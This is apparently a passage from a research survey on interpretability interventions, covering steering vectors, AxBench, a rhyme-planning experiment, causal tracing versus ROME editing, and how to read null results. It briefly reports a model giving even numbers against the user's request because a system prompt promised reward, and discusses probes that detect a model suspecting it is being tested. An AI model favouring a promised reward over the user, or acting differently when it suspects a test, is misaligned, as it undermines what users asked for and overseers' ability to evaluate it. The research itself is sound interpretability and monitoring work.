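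The effect on what the model wrote was also quite different from the NIE. For high stakes, steering at twice the distance between the class means gave an NIE of 1.34 on real conversations, but a different model's rating of how strongly the replies showed the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. For sycophancy, one setting raised the rating from about 1 to 9.71, but the NIE was negative and coherence fell to 2.88. Layers chosen by the NIE are therefore not necessarily the best for changing behaviour. The low coherence may also come from steering too strongly, since adding vectors at five consecutive layers can produce several times the intended change.

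Bazzani and Mossing tried steering at several layers of Qwen3-8B and kept the one that gave the most coherent and effective results, layer 12 of 36. This layer is half as deep as the one their NLA was trained on.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that scores detection and steering separately. It tests 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models (layers 10 and 20 in the 2B model, layers 20 and 31 in the 9B model). It rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is, then takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, so a vector gets no credit for producing the concept in broken sentences.

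Methods that were good at detection were not always good at steering. The difference between class means was among the best at detection, but asking for the concept in the prompt beat every other method at steering. SAEs did comparatively badly at both. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which also used two layers of Gemma-2-9B, argues in reply that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Two layers per model can show that a method's score depends on depth, but are too few to find the best depth for either task.

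### The rabbit and the mouse

The rhyme experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows that an intervention at a single layer can be hard to interpret. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit several times.

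To test whether this was a plan, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and steered with the difference between the AR's vectors for the two versions:

Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig

They then changed the activation h at the line break, at the layer the NLA was trained on:

h' = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped using "rabbit". But fewer than 80% of the completions ended in "mouse" or "house", because the text became partly incoherent, with phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This fits the overall success rate of roughly half.

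They also tried patching, which replaces the whole activation with the edited reconstruction at the original length:

h' = ‖h‖ · ĥ_edit/‖ĥ_edit‖

This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same intervention consistently produced "mouse" when it used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

This contrast suggests that the NLA for Opus 4.6 was at the wrong layer, a possibility Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention. They also suggest that the plan could be spread over several tokens, or that the AR could reconstruct it badly. Since the model and its NLA changed along with the layer, the comparison can't separate these explanations.

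Patching may also have failed because it made a smaller change. If the two reconstructions have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, their difference has length √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32. Patching then changes the part related to the rhyme by about a third of the activation's length, while steering at α = 0.5 changes it by half. Patching also discards everything the AR failed to reconstruct, including any information the model needs for the rest of the line.

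Without using the NLA, a researcher could take the real activation at the line break of a couplet that the model normally ends on "mouse" and patch it into the rabbit couplet at one layer at a time. If this changed the rhyme at some layers but not at the NLA's layer, the layer would be the likely problem. If it changed the rhyme at the NLA's layer too, the reconstruction would be the more likely problem. If it didn't change the rhyme at any layer, the plan would probably depend on several tokens.

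Steering may have changed a plan, or it may have just made the word "mouse" more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this question with a different experiment. They told the model in a system prompt that it would get a reward for even numbers, then asked for an odd one in the user message. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations of one token in the system prompt, averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations, and added the average at that token. With this change, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number.

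The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so this is better evidence that the NLA had found a belief that influences the output. However, the model's behaviour in this setting depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public API.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that locating where a model stores a fact and then intervening there didn't help, although the Haiku result might suggest that approach.

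They located facts by *causal tracing*. In one example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability comes back:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

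Hase and colleagues measured the tracing effect for 652 facts by restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time. They then edited each fact with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If localization helped, edits should have worked best at the layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Across all tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

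Those percentages exaggerate how much the choice of layer matters. ROME had an average success score of 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from ROME's failure at the last layer, and scores varied little across the other layers, so there was little for causal tracing to predict.

This ceiling is only part of the explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, other measures of success, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when the task closely resembled tracing, with noise added to the subject and an edit that made the model give the right answer anyway.

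Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model has gathered at others. ROME also adjusts the weights until the false answer becomes likely, so it can make up for a poor layer with a stronger edit. The patch in the rhyme experiment had no adjustable strength, which may be why the layer seemed to matter more there. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters, so their result may not apply to plans or beliefs about a situation. The result is still a good reason to choose an intervention layer by trying interventions, even when a reading method points clearly to one layer.

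### What a null result means

Suppose a probe reads "this is a test" very accurately at layer 20, but ablating its direction there doesn't change the model's behaviour. The model may not use the belief for this behaviour, or the researcher may have intervened too late, missed copies of the information at other tokens, or removed the wrong direction. The Othello probes show how easily a researcher can choose the wrong direction. A probe that classified pieces as black or white reached only about 75% accuracy at every layer, because the model represents them as "mine" and "yours". Someone who steered with the black and white directions could have wrongly concluded that the model ignores the board.

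Patching in the whole activation from a contrasting prompt, at the same token and layer, helps to narrow this down:

| Patching the whole activation | Changing only the direction | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the behaviour | Changes the behaviour | The direction affects the output from this layer |
| Changes the behaviour | No effect | The direction is wrong, the change is too weak, or the model uses something else in the activation |
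| No effect | No effect | This token and layer don't determine the behaviour by themselves, so the test says little about the direction |
| No effect | Changes the behaviour | The change may be too strong, giving the model an activation that it would never produce |

The sample also has to be large enough. If none of 24 steered replies shows the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%.

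After a null result, the researcher can report that removing this direction, at this layer and these tokens, changed the behaviour by less than a stated amount on these prompts. To claim that the model doesn't use the property, they would also need null results at the other layers and with several layers changed at once, along with a comparable intervention that did have an effect. Monitoring doesn't require settling whether the model uses the property, because a probe can reliably detect that a model suspects it is being tested even if the suspicion doesn't affect that reply.
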